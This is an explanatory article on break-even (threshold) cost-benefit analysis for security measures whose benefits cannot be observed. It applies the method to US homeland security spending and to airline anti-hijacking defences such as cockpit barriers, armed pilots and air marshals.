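# Break-even cost-benefit analysis for security measures whose benefits cannot be observed

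## What is a break-even analysis, and how is the threshold worked out?

Break-even analysis, or threshold analysis, is a way to judge whether a measure is worth its cost when its benefits cannot be observed. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an analyst adds up the benefits in money and subtracts the costs. In a break-even analysis, the analyst treats one quantity, such as the attack rate, as unknown, sets the benefits equal to the costs and solves for it. The result is a threshold, for instance one attack every 20 years. The measure repays its cost if attacks would happen more often than that without it.

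The method suits security because the attacks a measure prevents cannot be observed. Suppose a city puts guards in its railway stations for a year, and nobody attacks the stations. The guards may have scared off a bomber, or there may have been no bomber. The city records zero attacks in either case, and it might have recorded zero without the guards too.

Doctors face this difficulty with any single patient, but medical researchers get around it by comparing thousands of people who took a drug with thousands who did not. Analysts cannot do the same for terrorism in the United States. RAND, a US policy research institute, explains in its 2012 account of a workshop on border-security rules that attacks and attempts have been few, and differ so much from one another that they are a poor guide to the next one. It adds that even where the history gives some idea of the risk before a rule, an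 analyst who sees the risk change afterwards cannot tell whether the rule caused the change.

US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their major rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees this work, set out how to do it in Circular A-4, which appears as an appendix to OMB's *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003). OMB issued a revision in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, according to the Harvard analyst Lisa Robinson. The 2003 text instructs agencies that cannot put a dollar value on an important benefit to ask "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. If an agency cannot measure the costs, it asks how large they would have to be to bring the net benefit to zero.

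The National Academies' *Methods and Limitations of Regulatory Assessment* (2018) ranks break-even analysis below two other methods. Full cost-benefit analysis comes first, for cases where an agency can price every cost and benefit. Cost-effectiveness analysis comes next, for cases where the agency can count the benefit (stream miles cleaned, for example) but not price it, so it works out the cost of reaching a target. Break-even analysis comes last, for cases where the agency cannot even count the benefit.

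In the circular's question, the unknown is a sum of money. Security analysts can make a fair estimate of what a bombing would cost, but they don't have a good idea of how often bombings would happen, so they usually use the cost estimate to solve for the frequency.

### Pricing an attack

The benefit of a security measure is the harm it prevents. Nobody knows which year that harm would have come, so analysts use a yearly average. If an attack does $10 billion of damage and happens once every 50 years on average, the expected loss is $10 billion divided by 50, or $200 million a year. In a typical half-century, 49 years would cost nothing and one would cost $10 billion, but the calculation needs a yearly average that analysts can compare with a yearly budget.

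When many kinds of attack are possible, the analyst multiplies the loss from each by its yearly probability and adds up the results. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) does this for a rule that would require people to show a passport or similar document at US land borders. Its figures come from a model built for insurers, which covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. The model's standard estimate is about 450 deaths and $1.3 billion of property losses in an average year.

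Working with averages treats a certain loss of $200 million and a one-in-fifty chance of losing $10 billion as equally bad, though most people would not if the money were theirs. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, defend the practice for governments, which can absorb large losses where a household would go bankrupt, and they note that OMB requires agencies to use expected values. LaTourrette and Willis are less comfortable with it, and think it may be justifiable to pay more for protection than the average loss it removes when that loss would be irreversible.

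To add 450 deaths to $1.3 billion of property, an analyst has to express both in the same unit. The standard tool is the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, though the name misleadingly suggests a price on a person. Suppose a safety improvement lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people. On average, one fewer of them dies each year, although nobody will know which one. If each would pay $14.20 for the improvement, the group would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death, and that amount is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) now uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

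Small reductions in the risk of death have no market price, so economists estimate the value of a statistical life indirectly. Many studies measure how much more a job pays when it carries an extra yearly risk of death of about one in 10,000, compared with a safer job that is otherwise similar. Others look at what people spend on safer products, or ask them in surveys what they would pay to reduce a risk. In 2003 OMB put most of the resulting estimates between roughly $1 million and $10 million. It also warned agencies that the figure applies only to small risks and not to any identifiable person.

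How much the tenfold range in the value of a life matters depends on the attack. In the insurers' model, deaths account for between 20 and nearly 70 percent of the total loss, depending on how one values them. LaTourrette and Willis found that raising the value of a statistical life from $3 million to $6 million increased the yearly expected loss from $2.7 billion to $4.1 billion. For the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, Stewart and Mueller count nearly 3,000 deaths as a loss of about $20 billion. Physical damage adds about $30 billion, and the wider harm to the US economy adds between $50 billion and $150 billion. For an attack on that scale, the uncertainty about the economic harm is several times larger than the entire loss from deaths.

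Analysts also disagree about whether a death from terrorism should count for more than a death on the road. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, mention a study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that recommended doubling the usual value. They prefer to keep the usual value and add the economic, social and psychological damage separately in each case, which at least lets a reader see what the total includes. James Hammitt, an economist at Harvard and Toulouse, told the RAND workshop that some extra weight was plausible, but that there was little information on how much, and that the literature suggested a factor much smaller than ten.

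### The formula and its three solutions

Stewart and Mueller put the whole calculation in one line. With the terms slightly renamed, it reads:

**net benefit = attack rate × loss per attack × risk reduction − cost**

The attack rate is the expected number of attacks a year. Stewart and Mueller call it a probability and write it as a percentage, so 240 percent in their tables means 2.4 attacks a year. The loss per attack is the money value of the deaths, damage and wider economic harm from one successful attack. Risk reduction is the degree to which the measure foils, deters or disrupts attacks, or protects against them. Cost is the measure's annual cost.

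Now take an invented measure that costs $100 million a year and stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, each of which would do $10 billion of damage. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for the attack rate gives:

**break-even attack rate = cost ÷ (loss per attack × risk reduction)**

The break-even threshold is $100 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.02 attacks a year. The measure repays its cost if attacks would otherwise succeed more than once every 50 years.

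Sometimes an analyst has an estimate of the attack rate and doubts the measure. Then the same equation yields the effectiveness the measure would need:

**break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (attack rate × loss per attack)**

The denominator of this fraction is the expected yearly loss without the measure. If an attack would succeed once every 20 years, the expected loss is $500 million a year, and the measure has to remove at least 20 percent of it. If an attack would succeed only once every 200 years, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and the measure would have to remove 200 percent of it, which is impossible. LaTourrette and Willis call the required percentage reduction the critical risk reduction, and they conclude that a measure costing more than the entire loss it addresses cannot be justified on these grounds, however effective it is. A measure that costs nothing passes if there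 is any loss to reduce, and one that saves money passes regardless.

Expressing the threshold as a required risk reduction is useful because no measure can reduce risk by more than 100 percent. If a measure would have to reduce risk by 200 percent to cover its costs, it cannot break even, provided the estimate of the loss is right. An attack rate has no such limit, so an official cannot judge a threshold of three attacks a year without some idea of how likely attacks are.

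The third solution is a budget:

**most that is worth spending = attack rate × loss per attack × risk reduction**

If an official expects one successful attack every 20 years and believes the measure would stop half of them, the measure breaks even at a cost of $250 million a year. The break-even cost falls to $25 million a year if the official expects one every 200 years.

All three are the same equation, which uses only multiplication and division, so an error in one input throws the result off by the same factor. An analyst who overstates the loss per attack tenfold gets a break-even attack rate ten times too low, which makes the measure look ten times easier to justify than it is.

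### What the analyst estimates and what the official decides

Cost is normally the most certain input. The National Academies point out that agencies propose specific requirements, which accountants and engineers have methods for pricing. Costs that depend on how businesses and travellers react are harder to estimate. The analyst also has to convert a one-off purchase into a yearly cost. Equipment that costs $1.5 billion and lasts 20 years comes to about $100 million a year at a discount rate of 3 percent, the rate at which the analyst reduces the value of future money. Stewart and Mueller use that rate to spread the price of cockpit barriers over the life of an aircraft.

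Estimates of the loss per attack come from past attacks and models, with the uncertainties already described. Stewart and Mueller list expert opinion, scenario analysis, past performance data and engineering models of reliability as possible sources for the risk reduction, and they concede that information on detection rates is scarce. They calculate a threshold for the attack rate instead of estimating the rate itself, and they say it is the decision-maker's prerogative to judge, with expert advice, whether the real threat is above or below that threshold.

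Break-even analysis still requires a guess about how likely an attack is. In slides for the RAND workshop, Hammitt points out that cost-benefit and break-even analysis use the same information and just present it differently. The guess goes into a cost-benefit analysis at the start, where it may be hidden in a single total, whereas in a break-even analysis someone with authority has to make it openly at the end. Hammitt assumes that the probability is much more uncertain than the losses and costs, in which case it makes sense to treat probability as the unknown.

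That assumption may not hold for risk reduction. Evidence on how often an armed guard would stop a determined attacker may be no better than evidence on how often attackers come. An analyst who solves for the attack rate has to fix the guard's effectiveness at some value, which makes the threshold look more certain than it is.

Jennifer Baxter, a consultant who worked on such analyses for US Customs and Border Protection, told the same workshop that the agency had tried two ways of framing the unknown reduction in risk. In one, analysts pick a specific kind of attack and calculate how far its probability would have to fall for the rule to break even. In the other, they start from an estimate of all terrorism risk in the country and calculate what percentage of it the rule would have to remove. The specific version is simpler, but the analyst has to choose an attack that the rule would plausibly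 affect, and a rule about passports could affect hundreds. The broad version avoids that choice but needs a large, expensive model. According to Baxter, neither approach helps in choosing between alternative rules that cost about the same, because their thresholds are also about the same.

### The baseline problem

A security measure almost never works alone. An attacker trying to seize an aircraft must get past intelligence services, document checks, searches, other passengers and a locked door. Officials call these layers of security, and Stewart and Mueller combine them by multiplying the chances of getting past each one. Suppose document checks stop 80 percent of attempts and searches stop half of the rest. The chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, so together the two layers stop 90 percent of attempts.

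The multiplication assumes that the layers work independently, which Stewart and Mueller say may not always hold. For example, better scanners make it harder to bring a gun on board, which improves an air marshal's odds later on. Assuming independence is still good enough to show the problem described next.

Suppose the invented $100 million measure is a third layer behind the other two and still stops half of the attempts that reach it. Out of 100 attempts, the other two layers stop 90 and the new measure stops 5 of the remaining 10, so 5 succeed. The risk reduction can correctly be described either as 5 percentage points, because the share of all attempts that fail rises from 90 to 95 percent, or as 50 percent of the risk that remains after the other two layers.

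The break-even threshold depends on whether the analyst counts attempted attacks, attacks that get past the other security layers, or attacks the measure averts. If a successful attack costs $10 billion, a measure that costs $100 million a year breaks even by averting one attack every 100 years. Out of every 20 attempts, the other layers stop 18 and the measure stops one of the remaining two. The measure therefore breaks even if there is one attempt every 5 years, which means one attack gets past the other layers every 50 years.

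| What the analyst counts | Protection assumed to be in place | Risk reduction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | None | 5 percentage points | One every 5 years |
| Attacks that would beat all the other layers | Everything except the new measure | 50 percent | One every 50 years |
| Attacks that the new measure averts | Not needed | Not needed | One every 100 years |

A break-even threshold can't be interpreted without its baseline, which is the protection the analyst assumes is already in place. With different baselines, the same measure might have a threshold of one attack every 5 years or one every 50 years. An official who hears the first figure may well decide that attacks are much rarer than that and cancel the measure, but the same official might approve it after hearing the second.

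In the bottom row of the table, LaTourrette and Willis divide the cost by the loss per incident. In their example, the border rule costs $425 million a year and a nuclear detonation causes an average loss of $42 billion, so the rule breaks even if it averts about one detonation every 100 years. This break-even rate equals the rate at which terrorists would have to attempt detonations only if the rule would stop every attempt. If the rule would stop one in ten, they would have to make ten times as many attempts for it to break even.

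DHS has used this kind of figure for a proposed programme to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive. The department took the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing as its loss and, as the National Academies describe it, calculated how often similar attacks would have to happen for the programme's benefits to offset its cost. Calculating the frequency from cost and loss alone means assuming that the programme reduces the risk by 100 percent. In *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, Farrow and Shapiro identify several key assumptions implicit in the department's method and argue for moving towards explicit cost-benefit analysis.

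Mixing the baselines is worse than leaving one out. If an analyst combines the rate of attacks that beat the other layers with a risk reduction of 5 percentage points, the formula gives a break-even rate of one such attack every 5 years, when the right answer is one every 50. This counts the effect of the other layers twice, because the analyst includes only the attacks that get past them and also reduces the measure's effect to allow for them.

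Stewart and Mueller use inconsistent baselines for the attack rate and the risk reduction. They define the attack rate as the likelihood of a successful attack "if the security measure were not in place", which means that all the other layers are working. But they state risk reductions in percentage points of all attempts. For example, a physical barrier in front of the cockpit raises the share of hijackings that fail from 93 to 98 percent, and they enter this as 5 percent. Measured against the hijackings that get past every other layer, the same barrier stops 75 percent. The break-even threshold differs by a factor of fifteen depending on which figure is used.

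The article's thresholds make sense as rates of attempts by people who have not yet faced any of the security layers, although the article describes them as rates of otherwise successful attacks. Readers who follow that description will think the measures much harder to justify than they are. The absolute thresholds need correcting, but the ranking of the measures still holds, because about one hijacking in fifteen gets past the other layers in the model, whichever single measure is added.

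Mueller and Stewart, writing a year later about US counterterrorism as a whole, give their baseline in the title of their main table as the attacks that would occur each year in the absence of all counterterrorism measures. This baseline is clear and fits with risk reductions in percentage points, but it is hard to imagine because nobody has seen the United States without any counterterrorism measures. The rate of attacks that get past every other layer is closer to something one could observe, at least before the new measure is introduced. After that, it too is a guess about what would have happened without the measure.

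The two baselines also behave differently when the rest of the system changes. Suppose the other layers improve and now stop 95 percent of attempts. The threshold for the $100 million measure doubles if it is counted in attempts, from one every 5 years to one every 2.5 years. If it is counted in attacks that beat the other layers, it stays at one every 50 years, but such attacks are now half as common. The measure is harder to justify in both cases, but on the second baseline the change appears only in the official's estimate of the threat, so an official who still uses last year's estimate will miss it.

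### From one number to a table

With the baseline settled, there is still the matter of the inputs. The loss per attack and the risk reduction are both uncertain, and a single threshold hides that. The usual remedy is to calculate the threshold for several values of each and print the results in a grid. For the invented measure, counting attacks that would beat all the other layers, the grid looks like this:

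| Share of those attacks that the measure stops | $1 billion per attack | $10 billion per attack | $100 billion per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | One every 2.5 years | One every 25 years | One every 250 years |
| 50 percent | One every 5 years | One every 50 years | One every 500 years |
| 75 percent | One every 7.5 years | One every 75 years | One every 750 years |

The threshold changes by a factor of three down a column and by a factor of 100 across a row. For this measure, then, the kind of attack it is for matters much more than whether it stops a quarter or three quarters of the attacks. A single threshold of one attack every 50 years would not have shown this.

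Published tables follow the same plan. Stewart and Mueller tabulate four sizes of loss against three risk reductions for each aviation measure, and for body scanners they also simulated the uncertain inputs. Mueller and Stewart use six risk reductions and six losses, from a shooting that costs $100 million to a nuclear bomb in New York that costs $5 trillion. They say the approach gives decision-makers a coherent view of how the quantities interact but "does not of itself make the decision".

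A grid can also show the required risk reduction in each cell. LaTourrette and Willis built one for the border rule, which costs about $360 million a year. The rows are five ways of valuing deaths and injuries, and the columns are three levels of terrorism risk: the insurers' standard estimate, half of it and double it. The break-even risk reduction ranges from 3.5 percent in the cell most favourable to the rule to 35 percent in the least favourable. They stress that such figures show only what a rule needs to achieve, not whether it will achieve it.

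The results are quite useful to an official despite their tenfold spread. Suppose the official believes that checking documents at the border would cut terrorism losses by 20 percent. The rule then passes in 12 of the 15 cells, failing only for someone who thinks the risk is half the standard estimate and values a death at $3 million or less. If the official instead believes in a cut of 5 percent, the rule passes in just two cells, both of which assume twice the standard risk and a value of $6 million per death.

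## How many attacks would have to be averted to justify US homeland security spending?

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, have applied the same arithmetic to most of what the United States added to its domestic defences after September 11, 2001. They estimate that annual spending on domestic counterterrorism, in 2010 dollars, was about $25 billion before the attacks and had risen by about $75 billion a decade later. Federal agencies account for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence aimed at domestic threats for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion.

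In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) exclude another $57 billion a year that they could have counted, mostly indirect costs such as passengers' time in airport queues and lost economic output. Including it would raise every threshold below by about three quarters.

They have no measurement of the risk reduction, so they assume one. In the 2014 version, they assume that pre-2001 security measures and a more watchful public together cut the risk by 45 percent, and that the new spending cuts it by another 50 percentage points, so only one attack in twenty would succeed. They think this overstates the effect of the new spending. Passengers and crew, at no cost to the taxpayer, overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009. Michael Sheehan, a former New York City deputy commissioner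 for counterterrorism, credited the big successes since 9/11 to capabilities the country already had.

The table below rearranges theirs. The middle columns give the number of attacks that terrorists would have to carry out if there were no counterterrorism measures for the $75 billion to break even. The last column gives the number that the new spending itself would have to avert.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Threshold at 10 percent risk reduction | At 50 percent | At 90 percent | Attacks averted |
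|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 7,500 a year | 1,500 a year | 833 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 1,500 a year | 300 a year | 167 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 150 a year | 30 a year | 17 a year | 15 a year |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | About 4 a year | Three every 4 years | One every 2.4 years | One every 2.7 years |
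| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | Three every 4 years | One every 7 years | One every 12 years | One every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | One every 7 years | One every 33 years | One every 60 years | One every 67 years |

For the spending to break even at the 50 percent that Mueller and Stewart assume, the country would otherwise have to suffer 300 attacks a year like the one in Boston, 30 a year like the one in London, or three on the scale of 9/11 every four years. They call these numbers implausibly high and conclude that the rise in spending was probably too large.

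The losses in the second column depend heavily on what happens after an attack. The loss listed for the Boston bombing is five times that for the Fort Hood shooting, even though the bombers killed three people and the Fort Hood gunman killed 13. Most of the difference comes from the four-day manhunt in Boston, which closed businesses in a city that produces nearly $1 billion of output a day.

### How 1,667 attacks became 300

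Three years earlier Mueller and Stewart had published a more startling number. In the 2011 article, the same $75 billion needed 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, or more than four a day. The article gives the sum in full:

**$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year**

Mueller and Stewart had changed two inputs by 2014. In 2011 they credited the old measures and the watchful public with 50 percent of the risk reduction and the new spending with 45 percent. In 2014 they reversed the two figures, which by itself lowers the threshold only from 1,667 attacks to 1,500. The rest of the fall comes from the assumed loss from the Times Square bomb. In 2011 they put it at $100 million, which they considered high for a small attack. In 2014 they moved the bomb to the $500 million column, alongside the Boston bombing, which had happened in the meantime.

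Mueller and Stewart did not keep using the new price. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014) returned to the figure of 1,667 attacks only a few months after the article that gave 300.

The headline number depends mostly on which attack the writer chooses as the unit. In every row of the table, the spending has to avert $75 billion of damage a year. That sounds absurd when expressed as 1,667 car bombs a year. One 9/11 every two or three years still sounds like a lot, but a reader who remembers the autumn of 2001 might at least consider it.

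The 1,667 figure also has a baseline problem of the kind described earlier. The later paper correctly treats it as the number of attacks in a country with no security at all, but the 2011 article presents it as the number that the spending would have to foil. Spending that stops 45 percent of 1,667 attacks foils 750, or about two a day, which is enough to cover the cost.

### The FBI's budget, and a count in lives

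A smaller budget needs fewer averted attacks to justify it. The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, so Mueller and Stewart divide every entry in their table by 25. They also assume that the FBI cuts the risk by 90 percent. Under these assumptions, the FBI would justify its spending by averting about six Boston-type attacks a year, or one attack on the scale of 9/11 every 60 years. They accept that some people would find the second figure plausible enough to justify the money.

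The result depends heavily on the 90 percent figure, which is higher than the 50 percent they allow for the entire $75 billion. The higher figure makes sense only if it refers to attacks that nobody else would have stopped. At 50 percent, the FBI's spending breaks even only if an attack on the scale of 9/11 would otherwise occur at least once every 33 years.

Mueller has also done the calculation in lives. In *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), a chapter for the libertarian Cato Institute, he takes OMB's figure of $72 billion for all domestic counterterrorism spending in 2016 and divides it by $15 million per life. To break even, the spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 9/11.

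The break-even number of lives saved has also changed. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) put it at nearly 11,500, which implies a value of about $6.5 million per life. Most of the drop to 4,800 comes from using the doubled value of a life that the DHS study recommended. The higher value is meant to cover much of an attack's indirect damage, and it may do so for a shooting. But it falls well short for 9/11, where nearly 3,000 deaths at $15 million each come to about $45 billion, compared with a total loss of $200 billion. Measuring benefits in lives saved therefore undervalues preventing the attacks that most affect the result.

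Other public spending does pass a break-even test measured in lives saved. Mueller and Stewart apply the test to the Los Angeles police, who cost $1.3 billion a year and would have to save about 185 lives a year, valued at $7 million each, to justify that cost. The city has some 300 homicides and about as many traffic deaths a year, and both numbers would plausibly be much higher without any police.

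### The evidence on plots

Mueller and Stewart use the plots that came to light to argue that the thresholds are too high to be met. They count 54 cases in the twelve years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence inside the United States. These terrorists killed 19 Americans, 16 with guns and three with homemade bombs. Some plotters had small plans, such as setting off a grenade in a shopping mall's rubbish bin. Others planned to topple skyscrapers or bring down the Brooklyn Bridge but had no realistic means of doing so.

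If all 54 had succeeded and each had done as much damage as the Boston bombing, the loss would have been $27 billion over twelve years. According to the 2011 article, governments spent an extra $580 billion on homeland security in the decade after 2001.

The count of 54 plots may be too low because some were never made public. Mueller and Stewart reply that the police rarely keep quiet about a success, and that when Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked officials for examples of undisclosed plots, even in general terms, they gave her none. Prosecutors do bring lesser charges against many suspects, and one FBI estimate is that only a quarter of terrorism cases lead to terrorism charges. But even four times the 54 plots would be only 18 a year, and the spending has to avert 150 attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing each year.

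Newer counts are similar. *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists 140 jihadist attacks and plots between January 1994 and January 2025. That is about 4.5 a year, the same rate as 54 in twelve years. Its list for all ideologies has 740 entries, or 24 a year. *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* (Kurzman 2026) counts 159 deaths since 9/11, between six and seven a year, and the Cato Institute (2022) attributes another seven or eight a year to far-right and racist terrorists. The toll may be rising. *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (Vision of Humanity 2026) reports that terrorism deaths in the West rose by 280 percent in 2025. If the US toll rose that much from its long-run average, it would reach about 50 a year, compared with a threshold of 4,800 lives.

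All of these counts come from a country with the security measures in place, and a defender of the spending will say that the measures keep the counts so low. Part of that reply concerns would-be attackers who never start a plot, which a later section discusses. But Mueller and Stewart's assumptions allow a partial check. If the measures together stop 95 percent of attacks, the other 5 percent still succeed, and everyone can see those.

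If the threshold of 300 Boston-type attacks a year were met, 15 would be expected to succeed each year despite the security measures, but the country had one in twelve years. At the threshold for London-type attacks, three would be expected to succeed every two years, and there have been none on that scale. The real rate of small and medium attacks is therefore far below the threshold, unless the measures stop very nearly all of them.

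The check is much weaker for 9/11. Three attempts every four years, with one in twenty succeeding, would mean one success about every 27 years. It has been 25 years since 9/11, so the lack of a second such attack is roughly what one would expect even if the spending were breaking even. The years before 2001 provide stronger evidence, because with only the old security in place, more than half of the attempts should have succeeded, or about four a decade, and none did. Someone who thinks al-Qaeda became a new kind of threat around 2001 can reasonably discount this evidence.

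### Rare, enormous attacks

This weakness matters because a few enormous attacks account for most of the harm. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts 3,577 people murdered by terrorists on US soil from 1975 to 2025. *Assessing the Extent of Political Violence in America* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, attributes 83 percent of terrorism deaths since 1975 to 9/11.

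Each entry in Mueller and Stewart's table treats one type of attack as if it were the only type, which obscures the fact that expected losses from different types add up. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear explosion is an expected loss of $50 billion a year, as much as the losses from 100 Boston bombings. A large error in an official's estimate of the number of small plots would therefore matter less than a small error in the estimate of the nuclear risk.

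Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, point out that probability estimates for the largest attacks are unstable because so few have occurred, and that the wrong statistical model can badly understate the chance of such an attack.

Experts have disagreed about the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack by enough to change whether the spending is justified. In 2004 Graham Allison, who wrote *Nuclear Terrorism*, reported the judgement that such an attack on America within ten years was more likely than not, which is about 7 percent a year. If the target were Manhattan and the new spending would stop half of such attacks, the benefits would be worth twice the $75 billion spent. Mueller thinks the chance is vanishingly small, and no such attack occurred in those ten years.

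Mueller and Stewart's better reply is that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should pay to track nuclear material and run stings against smugglers, because most homeland security spending would do little against an atomic explosion. This is an objection to that row of the table, which assumes the spending would stop 50 percent of attacks. If the $75 billion would stop only one nuclear attack in a hundred, the threshold for Grand Central rises from one attack every 33 years to three every two years, far above the rate implied by even Allison's odds.

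They can't use that reply for a repeat of 9/11, because much of the money is meant to stop hijackers. Instead they argue that 9/11 was an aberration. In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) note that US intelligence agencies expected a second and worse wave of attacks within months, and that almost no terrorist act before or since had done a tenth as much damage. The second claim is out of date, at least for deaths, since Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. Still, calling 9/11 an aberration is an effective argument against the $75 billion, which breaks even only if such attacks are common, but a poor one against the FBI's $3 billion, which would break even by averting one in a lifetime.

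### The wars that followed

The $200 billion loss that Mueller and Stewart count for 9/11 excludes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (Crawford 2021) estimates the cost at about $8 trillion. According to the news site Portside, $1.1 trillion of that is homeland security spending, which leaves roughly $6.9 trillion, or about 35 times the $200 billion loss. If another 9/11 would lead to equally expensive wars, the break-even threshold drops from three averted attacks every four years to one every 47 years.

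Mueller and Stewart answer that one could just as well count the wars as a cost of counterterrorism, which makes the spending look worse. The Cato Institute's *Counter Terrorism Spending* does something similar, starting from an estimate by the Stimson Center. The Center for Public Integrity's *The United States has spent at least $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism* reports that this estimate came to at least $2.8 trillion since 9/11, including the wars. To break even, that spending would have had to save 11,796 lives a year.

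Mueller and Stewart also argue that the wars were a choice, and that the cheapest counterterrorism measure is not to overreact. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India airliner that had left Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did on 9/11. It tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, but did not invade another country.

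Advice not to respond to an attack with war is sound for a president, but it doesn't much help an official who expects the president to ignore it. If another 9/11 would lead to another war, preventing the attack saves the cost of the war, however foolish the war would be. This reply works better against the idea that security spending kept the United States out of war, since Mueller and Stewart point out that the country paid for both security and war after 2001.

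### The last dollar

Even if the $75 billion as a whole fails the test, a budget officer can't tell from that result which parts to cut. Suppose $15 billion of it averts $60 billion of damage a year and the other $60 billion averts nothing. The total fails because it costs $75 billion and averts only $60 billion of damage, but cutting the useful $15 billion would allow another $60 billion of damage a year.

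Mueller and Stewart admit that increases in spending are harder to evaluate than the overall level. One could still judge an increase from the overall result by assuming that governments buy the best measures first. Each extra dollar would then achieve less than the one before, so if the average dollar is not worth its cost, the last dollar must not be either. Mueller and Stewart use this assumption to argue that the older security measures deserve much of the credit. They cite research on shopping centres by Tom LaTourrette and colleagues, in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances cost more and cut it by only 15 percent.

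*Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* also criticises DHS for not putting cheap, effective measures first. If this is right, the last dollar could be better spent than the first, and knowing that total spending fails the break-even test helps very little in deciding which programmes to keep.

A related objection is that some of the money pays for things other than protection from terrorists, such as border patrols. Mueller and Stewart reply that they count only the increase in spending since 2001, which they attribute overwhelmingly to fear of terrorism. They say that even if only half of the increase went to counterterrorism, the spending would still have to avert one Times Square-type attack a day to be justified.

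The calculation is hard to repeat with current spending because the Stimson Center relied on OMB's yearly report on homeland security spending across the government, which OMB stopped producing in fiscal 2018. The DHS budget is a bad substitute, since it includes border control and disaster relief and leaves out what other agencies spend. The Congressional Research Service puts the department's request for fiscal 2027 at $118.39 billion. Painter (2026), in *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, also counts $191.02 billion that a 2025 law provided for various purposes, nearly all of it available until fiscal 2029. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee document that is highly critical of the Trump administration, accuses it of diverting resources away from counterterrorism. The department's budget could therefore grow while its counterterrorism spending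 shrinks.

CSIS concludes that jihadist terrorism in the United States doesn't merit additional resources for now, although international terrorist organisations still merit counterterrorism efforts. This conclusion concerns additional spending, so one can accept it without any view on whether the first $75 billion was worth it. Mueller and Stewart want each measure assessed separately. They think strengthened cockpit doors look worth the money but air marshals do not.

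## Which defences against hijacking pass the test?

In their 2013 article on aviation, Stewart and Mueller consider three defences against a repeat of 9/11, in which a small team seizes an airliner and flies it into a building. Secondary barriers are lightweight gates that the cabin crew close before anyone opens the cockpit door in flight. Armed pilots are volunteers whom the government allows to carry guns in the cockpit. Air marshals are armed federal officers who travel among the passengers, generally in first class, where they can watch the cockpit door. The barriers would cost $13.5 million a year, while the armed pilots cost $22 million and the marshals $1.2 billion.

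### What the other layers stop

A new measure can only stop hijackers who would have got past all the others. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, lists 21 layers of security, and 11 of them could keep a hijacker from boarding. These include intelligence work, the no-fly list, document checks and checkpoint searches. Stewart and Mueller give each of the 11 a 10 percent chance of stopping an attempt, so the chance of getting past all of them is 0.9 to the power of 11, or 31 percent.

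On board, they give passengers a 5 percent chance of stopping the hijackers, the crew 10 percent, and any other police officer who happens to be on the flight 1 percent. The hardened cockpit door, which airlines had to install by 2003, gets 75 percent. The share of attempts that succeed is then:

**0.314 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.066**

Out of 100 attempts, about 93 fail and between six and seven succeed.

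These inputs are judgements, and most of them are low. Other researchers put the effectiveness of the checkpoint search alone at 50 percent, or at 75 to 85 percent. The 5 percent for passengers looks low given that they fought back on the fourth aircraft on 9/11, but RTCA, an aviation standards body, found that a trained team could rush an open cockpit door in seconds, before passengers understood what was happening. Low figures for the existing layers make any new measure look better, because they leave it more hijackers to stop. A measure that fails on these inputs would do worse on more realistic ones.

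### Adding one measure at a time

Stewart and Mueller use a loss of $50 billion per attack. Their upper figure for one aircraft is $100 billion, half the cost of 9/11, because two of the four aircraft did most of the damage. Their lower figure is $10 billion, based on the attack on the Pentagon. The damage there came to $700 million and the 184 deaths to about $1.2 billion, and they attribute the rest to disrupted business and lost tourism. They consider a $10 billion loss more plausible than another $100 billion loss, so $50 billion is a high estimate.

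They assume that a secondary barrier works as well as the hardened door and stops 75 percent of the hijackings that would otherwise succeed. Successes fall from 6.6 to 1.7 per 100 attempts, a risk reduction of 5 percentage points. Barriers for some 6,000 airliners at $30,000 each would cost $180 million, which they round up to $200 million and spread over 20 years. The threshold is:

**$13.5 million ÷ ($50 billion × 0.05) = 0.0054 attacks a year**

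That is roughly one attack every 200 years.

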